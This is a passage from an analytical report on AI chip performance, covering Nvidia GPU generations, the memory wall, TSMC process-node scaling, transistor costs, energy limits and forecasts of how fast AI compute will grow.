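| H100 (2022) | 4N, a 5 nm variant | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 700 W | $26,000–30,000 | 990 | 1,980 | – |
| B200 (2024) | 4NP | 2 × about 800 mm² | 208 billion | 1,000 W | about $37,000 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 (2025) | 4NP | 2 × about 800 mm² | 208 billion | 1,100 W | about $42,000 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 14,000 |
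| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 2 × about 800 mm² | 336 billion | 1,800–2,300 W | not public | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| Rubin Ultra (2027) | 3 nm | 2 dies, 4 in the original plan | not public | not public | not public | not public | not public | not public |
| Feynman (2028) | A16, 1.6 nm | stacked dies | not public | not public | not public | not public | not public | not public |

The prices of the A100, B200 and B300 are calculated from Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figures. The prices of the two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, are for the GB200 and GB300, which run about 10% faster than the versions in the table and can draw more power, up to 1,400 watts in some models. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives the size of Rubin's dies, and Jon Peddie Research gives Feynman's manufacturing process.

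Each step combines three factors. The gain from shorter numbers is the chip's speedup in its shortest format beyond its speedup with 16-bit numbers. The gain from more silicon is the increase in die area. The third factor is the growth in 16-bit speed per square millimetre, which reflects better transistors and design.

| Step | Total gain in shortest format | Shorter numbers | More silicon | Better silicon and design | Increase in maximum power |
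|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| H100 to B200 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| B200 to B300 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B300 to Rubin | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| A100 to Rubin | 112 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The sources of growth differ from chip to chip. The H100 gained mostly from better silicon and design. Without shorter numbers and a second die, the B200 would have been only about 15% faster than the H100, since both use versions of the same process. The B300 improved only at 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis confirms that Nvidia made room for the extra 4-bit units by removing units for longer number formats.

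Rubin's gains come from several changes, but not from die area. Chu and colleagues attribute its 3.5-fold advantage over the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic to 1.4 times as many cores, matrix units twice as wide, and a clock 1.25 times as fast. The wider matrix units help only with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Nvidia made space for the extra cores by moving to a denser process and putting the circuits for external connections on separate small dies.

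Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of 8.8 to the increase in peak speed. This is more than twice what two halvings normally bring, because Nvidia gave short formats a growing share of the silicon in both the B300 and Rubin. Only companies that train in 4 bits get the full gain. Those that train in 8 bits get a factor of 4.4, and those that train in 16 bits get no gain from shorter numbers.

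The factor of 6.6 from better silicon and design is also the product of three smaller factors. Transistors per square millimetre rose about 3.2-fold, and clock speed rose 1.7-fold, from 1.41 to 2.38 GHz. The remaining factor of 1.2 presumably comes from using a larger share of the transistors for matrix arithmetic. A faster clock needs more power, so part of the 1.7-fold gain comes from running chips hotter.

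Performance has grown less per watt than per square millimetre. At full power, an A100 does 0.78 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, a B300 about 2.0 and Rubin about 1.7. Rubin probably does somewhat better at its lower power setting, but its 16-bit efficiency is at best slightly above Blackwell's. With 4-bit numbers, Rubin does 15 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 13 trillion for the B300.

| Measure, A100 to Rubin | Gain in six years | Yearly growth |
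|---|---|---|
| Speed in shortest format | 112 | 120% |
| 16-bit speed | 12.8 | 53% |
| 16-bit speed per square millimetre | 6.6 | 37% |
| 16-bit speed per watt, at maximum power | 2.2 | 14% |

The 14% is far below the MIT researchers' long-run figure of 55% a year for speed per watt. Their trend starts in 2007 and includes the arrival of matrix units and 16-bit arithmetic, which every chip in this comparison already had. My calculation also depends heavily on which chip comes last. Ending with the B300 instead would give about 21% a year.

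### Sparse speeds and renamed racks

Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and calls it five times as fast as Blackwell. Its specifications list 50,000 as the sparse figure and 35,000 as the dense one, which is 3.5 times the GB200's dense 10,000.

Rubin detects and skips zeros in the data as it calculates, whereas earlier chips could skip them only if developers forced half of the weights to zero. Nvidia gives the example of attention, the step in which a model works out how much each earlier token matters. Many of the resulting scores are negligible, so the chip can drop them and do less work in the next multiplication. The speed-up depends on how many zeros the data contain, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt it will come close to the advertised figure.

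Nvidia has also changed what it counts as a GPU. In March 2025, according to TrendForce's *GTC 2025* (2025), its chief executive proposed counting dies instead of packages, which turned a rack of 72 GPUs into one of 144 without adding hardware. Nvidia went back to counting packages that December. As a result, "NVL576" meant a single rack of 144 four-die packages in the 2025 plans, but it means eight racks of 72 packages each in the 2026 plans.

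### The memory wall

A chip can only calculate as fast as its data arrive. The time a task takes is at least

the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second. Arithmetic has grown much faster than bandwidth, and engineers call the resulting limit the memory wall. In the MIT data for all datacenter GPUs, 16-bit speed grew 62% a year and bandwidth 23%, so the number of operations a chip can do per byte it reads grew by about a third each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a narrower gap across 47 AI chips, with speed doubling every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every four.

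Even the growth in bandwidth includes a one-time gain. When Nvidia switched its best GPUs to high-bandwidth memory in 2016, bandwidth more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second.

A language-model layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights, which take up 134 megabytes in 16-bit form. To process one token, an H100 running this layer reads every weight and does one multiplication and one addition with each.

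- Reading the weights at 3.3 terabytes a second takes 41 microseconds.
- The 134 million operations take 0.14 microseconds at 990 trillion FLOP/s.

The arithmetic units are therefore busy for about 0.3% of the time, and doubling their speed would not make the chip process tokens faster. If the chip processes 100 tokens together, it reads the weights once and uses each weight 100 times, so the arithmetic units run at a third of their peak speed. The arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights only when the chip processes about 300 tokens together.

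Training a model and reading a prompt both involve processing thousands of tokens at once, so their large multiplications can run close to peak speed. Writing an answer does not involve processing so many tokens at once, and Nvidia describes this phase as limited by memory. Other delays also slow training, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs achieve 20% to 70% of peak speed.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 16-bit operations per byte read | Operations per number read, shortest format |
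|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 0.73 | 26 | 52 |
| A100 (2020) | 2.0 | 156 | 312 |
| H100 (2022) | 3.3 | 300 | 600 |
| B200 (2024) | 8 | 281 | 563 |
| Rubin (2026) | 19.2 | 208 | 911 |

Most of the imbalance arose between 2016 and 2022, when matrix units multiplied the speed of arithmetic. Since the H100, bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit speed. The figures in the last column, which account for shorter numbers also taking less time to read, have risen by only about half in four years.

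Upgrading from an H100 to Rubin would cut the reading time in the example from 41 to 7 microseconds, a factor of 5.8. Storing the weights in about 4.5 bits instead of 8 would raise the gain for generating text to roughly tenfold. Peak speed in the shortest format rises 18-fold over the same two generations, so nearly half of that increase does not help with generating text.

Rubin's bandwidth comes from HBM4, a new generation of memory that doubles the number of data connections on each stack. Nvidia also asked suppliers to make memory that runs well above the standard speed. Nvidia first announced 13 terabytes a second, raised this to 22, and now lists 19.2 in its specifications. Chu and colleagues had predicted a shortfall because the suppliers were struggling to reach the higher speed.

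Another response is to avoid external memory for part of the work. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff. According to Patel and colleagues, the Groq chip that Nvidia is bringing to market has 500 megabytes of very fast memory on the die, compared with 288 gigabytes of slower memory beside a Rubin GPU. Nvidia plans to use Groq chips for the layers that need only weights and GPUs for attention, which has to store data about every earlier token. This makes answers faster but requires many more chips, since a large model's weights fill hundreds of Groq chips.

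### The memory shortage

Memory has also become scarce. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues described the supply of high-bandwidth memory as constrained and said the Groq chip has an advantage because it needs none.

The shortage has affected AI hardware unevenly. Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that conventional memory prices had risen sharply, while long-term contracts kept high-bandwidth memory prices steadier. Chip prices in Epoch AI's data show no sign of a shortage up to the end of 2025, and the H100's price fell every year.

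A complete rack is more exposed to the price of conventional memory than a GPU is, because its CPUs use it. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and up to 54 terabytes of conventional memory. Each $10 increase in the price per gigabyte of conventional memory would add as much as $540,000 to the cost of a rack without making it faster. That is up to $7,500 per GPU, or about a fifth of the price of a GB200.

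The shortage has also undermined one attempt to make AI hardware cheaper. Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX, a GPU for processing prompts, to use ordinary graphics memory, because processing prompts needs little memory bandwidth. The saving shrank as conventional memory became more expensive. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia then began to explore versions with high-bandwidth memory instead.

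## How fast are transistors still improving?

By the manufacturer's own figures, the density of logic transistors is growing by about 11% a year, compared with 41% under Moore's law. Energy per operation is falling slightly faster than 11% a year, and speed is rising more slowly. The memory cells on the same chips have hardly shrunk since 2020. Transistors probably kept getting cheaper down to 3 nm, but they seem likely to become more expensive at 2 nm.

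### What a new process node delivers

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main AI chips that Nvidia, Google and AMD design, so those chips improve only as fast as TSMC's transistors allow. TSMC gives its nodes names such as N3, N2 and A16. These names look like lengths of 3 nm, 2 nm and 16 ångströms (1.6 nm), but no part of a transistor has the length in its node's name.

People use "Moore's law" for four rates: how fast transistor density grows, how fast transistors gain speed at equal power, how fast energy per operation falls, and how fast the cost per transistor falls. Under Dennard scaling, the first three improved together, but they now improve at different rates.

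For each node, TSMC usually states a gain in speed at the same power and a cut in power at the same speed. A designer has to choose between them, because the power saving depends on keeping the old clock speed, which allows a lower voltage.

| Node | Compared with | Volume production | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Logic density | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | 2018 | up to +30% | −55% | 3 times | – |
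| N3E | N5 | N3 family from 2022 | about +20% | over −30% | 1.6 times | – |
| N2 | N3E | late 2025 | +10–15% | −25–30% | up to 1.2 times | 1.15 times |
| A16 | N2P | 2027 | +8–10% | −15–20% | – | 1.07–1.10 times |
| N2U | N2P | 2028 | +3–4% | −8–10% | 1.02–1.03 times | – |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.23 times | about 1.2 times |
| A13 | A14 | 2029 | not public | not public | 1.06 times | – |
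| A12 | A16 | 2029 | not public | not public | not public | not public |

N2P is a version of N2 that TSMC rates as 5% faster. Chip density is the density of a typical chip, which TSMC assumes is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). A16 will be ready in 2026, but TSMC expects volume production only in 2027 because the timing depends on its customers.

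TSMC's latest figures for A14 are slightly better than those in the table. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports a 14% gain in speed over N2P, which would be about 20% over the original N2.

The yearly rates from N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028 come from multiplying the gains between successive nodes. For logic density, the product is 1.6 × 1.2 × 1.23 = 2.4, or 11% a year over eight years. The earlier rates are calculated over the three or four years between N16 and N7 entering production.

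| Yearly improvement | N16 to N7 | N5 to A14 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic transistors per area | 32–44% | 11% |
| Operations per joule at equal speed | 22–31% | 12–14% |
| Speed at equal power | 7–9% | 5–6% |

In the industry's early decades, each node cut transistor dimensions by 30% and doubled density, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. The N7 node roughly kept to that pace, but progress slowed after it.

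A chip needs both space and power, so none of these rates alone shows how much faster it will get. Suppose a designer moves a chip from N2 to A14 and keeps its size and power the same. About 1.2 times as many arithmetic units fit. At the old clock speed, they would draw 84% to 90% of the old power, which leaves enough power to raise the clock speed by roughly 5%. The chip ends up about a quarter faster, or 8% a year over the three years between the two nodes. This is close to Dally's estimate that manufacturing contributes 10% a year.

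Nvidia's next process change will be larger because it skips a generation. Rubin uses a 3 nm process, and Feynman, due in 2028, will use A16. A16 offers about 1.25 times the chip density of N3E and up to 1.95 times as many operations per joule. A chip designer can get a larger single gain by skipping a node, but over the long run its gains from new processes can't come faster than the nodes improve.

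The pace of transistor improvement over the next few years is largely settled. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a node such as A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Any node that reaches high volume by about 2031 should therefore already be in development.

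### Koomey's law

Computers were becoming more energy-efficient at a steady rate long before AI chips. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s, a growth rate of 56% a year. When Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, or 31% growth a year. Over a decade, efficiency improves about 14-fold at the slower rate, compared with more than 80-fold at the earlier one.

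Some products improved faster. AMD made its laptop processors 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, doubling their efficiency every 1.2 years. Koomey, who checked the result, credited improved design, better optimisation and a strong focus on energy efficiency. Laptops also spend much of their time idle, so they can save energy in ways that a chip training a model around the clock can't.

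TSMC's node-by-node figures imply gains of only 12% to 14% a year since N5. Its target for A12, a node due in 2029, is 2.3 times the energy efficiency of N3P, an improved 3 nm process from late 2024, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on a TSMC event in Munich. Meeting that target would mean a slightly faster gain of about 18% a year.

In a talk reported by SemiWiki, TSMC also claimed a much larger gain of more than 140-fold in energy-efficient computing from 28 nm to N2, or about 42% a year over 14 years. This is hard to reconcile with TSMC's other figures. N7 cut power by 55% relative to N16, and N5, N3E and N2 each cut it by about another 30%, for a combined gain of about 6.5-fold. The step from 28 nm to 16 nm would have to supply the remaining factor of more than 20. The larger figure presumably includes better circuit design or uses a different measure.

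At the opposite extreme, Dally estimates a threefold gain in performance per watt from 28 nm to Nvidia's version of 5 nm. TSMC's figures for the steps from N16 to N5 alone multiply to slightly more than three. The true gain is probably between the two, and nearer to Dally's estimate.

### Memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking

Chips keep the data they are working on in static random-access memory (SRAM), which is used for caches and registers. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. Designers have already packed the transistors about as tightly as the manufacturing process allows, and small random differences between neighbouring transistors make very small cells unreliable.

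TSMC's cells have barely shrunk since N5 in 2020 (Le Comptoir du Hardware, *TSMC A14*, 2026). At 2 nm, a cell still measures 0.021 square micrometres. TSMC reportedly aims to reduce this by about 19%, to less than 0.017, with A14 (Design & Reuse, *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028*). Over the eight years from N5 to A14, that is less than 3% a year.

A square millimetre filled entirely with 0.021-square-micrometre cells would hold about 48 million bits. TSMC's N2 holds about 38 million, because the circuits that read and write the cells take up the rest of the area. A14 raises this to 48 million, which IT之家 gives as a 1.28-fold improvement over N2P.

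This matters for the density of a whole chip. If logic shrinks by a factor of 1.23, memory by 1.28 and analog circuits not at all, TSMC's typical chip shrinks to

0.5/1.23 + 0.3/1.28 + 0.2 = 0.84

of its old area, so density rises 1.19-fold, close to the 1.2 that TSMC states. Without the smaller memory cells it would rise only 1.10-fold. About half of A14's gain in chip density therefore comes from memory catching up after years of standing still.

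Inference chips that keep a model's weights on the die depend on SRAM the most. The 500 megabytes of SRAM on the Groq chip that Nvidia is bringing to market would take up about 105 mm² at N2's density and 83 mm² at A14's.

### Do transistors still get cheaper?

Moore's original argument was about the cheapest way to make a component. According to TechInsights, the cost per transistor fell 20% to 30% a year through the early decades of chip making. Many people in the industry think it stopped falling at the 28 nm node, around 2011.

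Zvi Or-Bach made that case in 2014. He runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops stacked chips and would benefit if ordinary shrinking no longer saved money. But Google's Milind Shah reached the same conclusion at a conference in 2023. Or-Bach quotes him as saying that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen." Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same finding as a cost increase since 2012.

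The evidence behind such claims is thin because chip makers keep their costs secret. According to a blog post by Cadence, which sells chip-design software, Greg Yeric of ARM pointed out that all the graphs of rising transistor costs came from one model-based report by the consultancy International Business Strategies. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* still relies on that consultancy's figures for the claim that costs have risen since 2011.

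SemiAnalysis found that moving to 3 nm would cut the cost per transistor by about 15% in the best case, where a design becomes 56% denser. It calls this the weakest improvement at any major node in more than 50 years. The same figures imply that a wafer costs about a third more. Most designs become only about 30% denser, so their cost per transistor would rise slightly unless their designers adapted them.

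Wafer prices allow a rough check with real AI chips. The cost of the silicon per transistor is

wafer price / (wafer area × transistors per mm²)

A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². The website Live in the Future has compiled estimated wafer prices from press reports and industry consultants. Combining them with the transistor counts and die sizes of Nvidia's chips gives the last column:

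| Process | Estimated wafer price | Nvidia chip | Silicon cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 | K20X (2012) | about $3.30 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 | A100 (2020) | $2.20 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 | H100 (2022) | $2.30 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 | B200 (2024) | $1.70 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | Rubin (2026) | $1.30 |

On these estimates, the cost of a transistor fell by about 60% in 14 years, or 6% a year. It kept falling after 28 nm, but far more slowly than before. The prices are uncertain, and the calculation leaves out defective dies, design costs and wasted silicon at the wafer's edge. Rubin's figure may be too low if Nvidia's transistor count includes the small dies that handle external connections.

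The next nodes look worse because wafer prices are reportedly rising faster than transistor density. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites reports of $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, about $30,000 for N2 and up to $45,000 for A16. Moving from a $20,000 3 nm wafer to a $30,000 N2 wafer raises the price by 50% but density by only 15% to 20%, so each transistor costs 25% to 30% more. At $45,000 per wafer, an A16 transistor would cost 70% to 80% more than an N3E one. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* also finds that cost per transistor was roughly flat for years and rises at N2 and A16.

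There are also general price increases. Design & Reuse cites media reports of rises of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes from 2026, and IT之家 mentions a possible rise of up to 20% in 2027.

These prices include TSMC's profit, however. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and if it were 50%, the same wafers would sell for about a third less. Higher prices could therefore partly reflect strong demand for AI chips and TSMC's lack of competitors, both of which could change.

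The wafer is also a small part of the price of an AI chip. About 64 dies of 800 mm² fit on one wafer. Even if half were unusable, the two dies in an Nvidia GPU would cost about $1,250 at $20,000 a wafer and $2,800 at $45,000. The difference is about 4% of the roughly $37,000 that buyers paid for a GB200. More expensive transistors would barely affect today's AI hardware prices, but they would matter much more if competition pushed chip prices down towards the cost of making them.

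### New transistors and new wiring

Since simple shrinking became difficult, each node has relied on changes to the transistor's structure or the wiring around it. Most of these changes also give one-time gains.

N2 introduced gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off. In the previous design, current flowed through a thin vertical fin, and the gate covered the fin on three sides. The new design replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. This gives the gate better control of the current, so the transistor leaks less when it is off and can work at a lower voltage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) attributes most of N2's improvement to these transistors and to tuning circuit designs and the process together. The main gain happens only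 once, because the gate already covers every side of each sheet. A14 will use a refined second generation of these transistors.

A16 moves the power supply to the back of the wafer. On older chips, power and signal wires share the space above the transistors, and thin power wires lose voltage. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. At that current, a resistance of only 40 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 0.05 volts, or 6% of the supply. Wider wires on the back reduce this loss and free the front for signals. The benefit is greatest for large, hot chips, and IT之家 reports that only AI companies currently want the process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* explains that the basic A14 will not use back-side power because it adds cost and design work. A12, a version of A14 with back-side power, will follow in 2029. TSMC can move the power wires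 to the back only once, though it can keep shrinking them there.

Stacking transistors is a possible next step. Logic circuits use pairs of complementary transistors, which now sit side by side. Stacking each pair could double the density, according to Constantin, but none of the nodes TSMC has announced up to 2029 does this. More layers could follow, but each would bring a smaller percentage gain. A second layer doubles the number of transistors, a third adds 50% and a fourth adds 33%. Each layer also needs more manufacturing steps, so the cost per transistor would fall less than density rises.

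TSMC plans to offer stacks of finished A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections between dies as in its N2 stacks (TSMC, 2026). As with Feynman's stacked dies, stacking saves space but doesn't make the transistors smaller.

The smaller updates between nodes add little. A13, for example, shrinks A14's patterns to 97% of their length and width, which reduces their area by 6%.

TSMC still has a major option that it isn't planning to use soon, high-NA lithography machines, which can print finer patterns than its current ones. Tom's Hardware reports that no TSMC node planned up to 2029 uses them. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, called them "very, very expensive" and said the company keeps finding ways to manage without them.

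### Forecasts of the end of shrinking

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) estimated when GPUs would stop improving. Its model, fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, predicts a chip's ordinary 32-bit speed from the size of its transistors and its number of cores. The paper extended the past trend in each until it reached a limit. In this projection, transistors stop shrinking at around 0.7 to 3 nm, and the number of cores stops growing when each core has as few transistors as it can work with. The median date was 2030 for the transistor limit and 2033 for the core limit. Projected speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

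AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, has already passed the lower end of that range, with a peak of about 163 trillion FLOP/s (1.6 × 10^14) in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It uses stacked dies, which the model leaves out. Nvidia's B200 reaches at most about half the MI300X's speed in this arithmetic, largely because Nvidia used the space for matrix units, which the model also omits. These units exceed the upper end of the range with 16-bit numbers. The model has been out of date for several years as a forecast of how fast AI chips could become.

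A more basic problem is that the model treats the names of process nodes as lengths. Epoch AI did this because names and true dimensions had shrunk together in the past. If they still did, going from 2 nm to 1.4 nm would double density, but TSMC expects its 1.4 nm node, A14, to be only about 1.2 times as dense as its 2 nm node, N2. The names are approaching 0.7 nm much faster than the transistors are approaching a physical limit, so the model predicts progress that is too fast at first and stops too early.

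The industry roadmap that Epoch AI cites projected that transistor shrinking would slow and level off around 2028. TSMC still plans to shrink its transistors in 2029, but by only 6%, so the roadmap may be nearly right. Constantin thought three-dimensional designs and advanced packaging could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, but that looks unachievable under TSMC's current plans.

Epoch AI also cites a 2021 estimate by a writer called Veedrac that transistor density could still grow 20- to 100-fold, which would take about 28 to 43 years at 11% a year. If the estimate is roughly correct, the difficulty and expense of each step will hold back chips long before they reach physical limits.

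### Limits on energy

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum energy efficiency of chips made with present technology, known as CMOS. They added up the least energy a chip could lose to switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. Their central estimate was about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Those chips had no 4-bit floating-point units, so the comparison required a conversion between formats.

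No chip has come near this limit. Rubin does about 15 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at full power, which leaves room for a roughly 300-fold improvement. Closing that gap would take more than 40 years at the 12% to 14% annual improvement of TSMC's recent nodes, or about 21 years at the 31% of Koomey's revised law.

A much lower bound on energy use comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

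E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Rubin uses about 6.6 × 10^−14 joules for each 4-bit operation, 23 million times as much.

An operation erases more than one bit, so the real gap is smaller. If a 4-bit operation erased 100 bits, Rubin would use about 230,000 times the energy set by Landauer's limit. Ordinary chips can't close the whole gap, because they lose energy in their wires and need signals strong enough to stand out from thermal noise. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the limit.

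## How fast will AI compute grow once the gains are used up?

As long as spending on AI hardware keeps rising by about 70% a year, the amount of new compute will roughly double every year, even if chips improve by only 10% to 20% annually. If spending grows only as fast as the economy, new compute will grow by 13% to 44% a year, depending on how fast chips improve.

### Candidate baselines

The proposed growth rates for chips, excluding one-time gains, range from 10% to 41% a year. They differ partly because different things can be scarce. A datacenter with a fixed supply of electricity benefits only from more operations per watt, and a company with a fixed budget needs more operations per dollar. If TSMC's factories are full, more compute requires more operations per square millimetre of silicon.

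Forecasts of total AI compute assume growth rates near the top of the range. Aschenbrenner assumes operations per dollar grow about 35% a year. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, also uses 35%, but for operations per area of silicon. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) uses 40% for operations per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year.

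| Candidate | Yearly growth | Gain in ten years | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing alone, in Dally's breakdown | 10% | 2.6 times | Chips get no more power, and only new processes help |
| Operations per joule, TSMC's N5 to A14 | 12–14% | 3.1–3.7 times | Clock speeds stay the same and designs don't improve |
| Epoch AI, performance per dollar | 32% | 16 times | The past trend continues, including its one-time gains |
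| "Everything else" in Nvidia's published speeds | 33% | 17 times | Chips keep getting larger and hotter |
| Aschenbrenner and Dean | 35% | 20 times | As above, per dollar or per area |
| Nesov | 40% | 29 times | The recent price trend continues |
| Moore's law | 41% | 32 times | Transistors double every two years, and speed doubles with them |

The rates from 32% to 40% come from years in which buyers were still collecting one-time gains, so they are probably too high as baselines. Aschenbrenner's 35% is also more of an assumption than a forecast. It is roughly the rate needed for a cluster with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4's cluster to cost $1 trillion in 2030. In the same appendix, he calls Moore's law "glacial" and expects growth in operations per dollar to slow, if anything. He estimates that the H100 offered perhaps 1.5 times as many operations per dollar as the A100 two years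 earlier (22% a year), and only with 8-bit numbers.

Nesov checks his rate against the cost of whole training systems, using 16-bit speeds. An H100 system cost about $45,000 per chip with everything included, and each chip does 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. A Blackwell system costs about $55,000 per chip, and each chip does 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. Operations per dollar doubled in two years, but speed per square millimetre rose by only about 15% from the H100 to Blackwell. Most of the gain came from a second die that Nvidia sold at a discount, and Nvidia can't keep cutting its margin indefinitely.

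Prices can also rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU went up by about 30% in early 2026 because demand grew faster than supply.

Epoch AI puts past growth in operations per watt at roughly 40% a year, but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29%. Its example, a B200 that performs three times as many operations per watt as the A100 of four years earlier, fits the lower rate better.

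A baseline growth rate of 10% to 15% seems right where electricity is the limit. For buyers with a fixed budget, 20% or somewhat more is plausible for some years, because competition could still lower prices.

### How the forecasts have done

Forecasters have so far underestimated spending more than they have misjudged hardware. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and a larger area of AI silicon would contribute a factor of 1.65.

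| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute by the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 18 million (Dean) | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold (Dean) | About threefold |
| AI investment in 2026 | About $500 billion (Aschenbrenner), $600 billion (Dean) | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| 16-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin | 6,000 trillion FLOP/s (Dean) | 4,000 trillion FLOP/s |

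Epoch AI estimated the outcomes in the first three rows. The last row is a reason to be cautious about baselines. Dean expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100, from a larger die, a denser process and small improvements elsewhere. It is only four times as fast with 16-bit numbers but 8.8 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, because Nvidia gave the shorter formats more of the silicon. Dean's forecast left out further gains from shorter numbers and overestimated the gains from everything else.

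Nesov's forecast concerns the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in raw speed in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, Nesov calculates, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable.

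In Nesov's model, once funding stops growing, the only growth left is the 40% a year from cheaper computing. The largest systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. That second increase would take 42 years if the remaining growth were 20% a year, and 80 years if it were 10%.

A commenter who uses the same starting rates as Dean objected that Nesov's method mixes technology with profit margins. The commenter preferred to estimate growth from silicon, expecting its area to grow by about 30% a year after the slowdown and its speed per area by 20%. At the combined rate of 56% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Nesov replied that removing chip makers' margins entirely would save less than three years. He was also wary of singling out one-time factors in Moore's law, because "a lot of it is probably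 built out of such factors."

Nesov has since suggested that model size grew fastest in the year from September 2025 to September 2026. He puts the largest practical models at about 2 trillion weights in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before.

The date when funding stops growing is the weakest part of the 2025 forecast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. By the third quarter, the company was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in 2023 (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). A $140 billion system in 2028 now looks easier to fund.

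In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the cost of computing would fall about a millionfold before levelling off. Epoch AI notes that this estimate already included gains from specialised hardware, economic efficiency and smaller transistors. At one doubling every 2.5 years, a millionfold improvement takes about 50 years. The six years since 2020 account for roughly a factor of five, so it is too early to say whether the estimated limit is right.

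### The case for continued fast growth

Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of Nvidia expect chips to keep improving much faster than transistors do. Dally's sources of further gains include shorter numbers, logarithmic numbers, networks with more zeros to skip, more efficient movement of data, and memory stacked closer to the arithmetic units. In 2024 he estimated that such measures could make hardware about ten times as efficient.

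A tenfold gain spread over ten years adds 26% a year. Combined with 10% a year from manufacturing, it gives

1.26 × 1.10 = 1.39

or about 39% a year, almost the rate of Moore's law. If Nvidia collected the gain in five years, growth would be 74% a year, followed by a sudden drop to 10%. Even on Dally's own figures, then, the case is for a delay of five to ten years.

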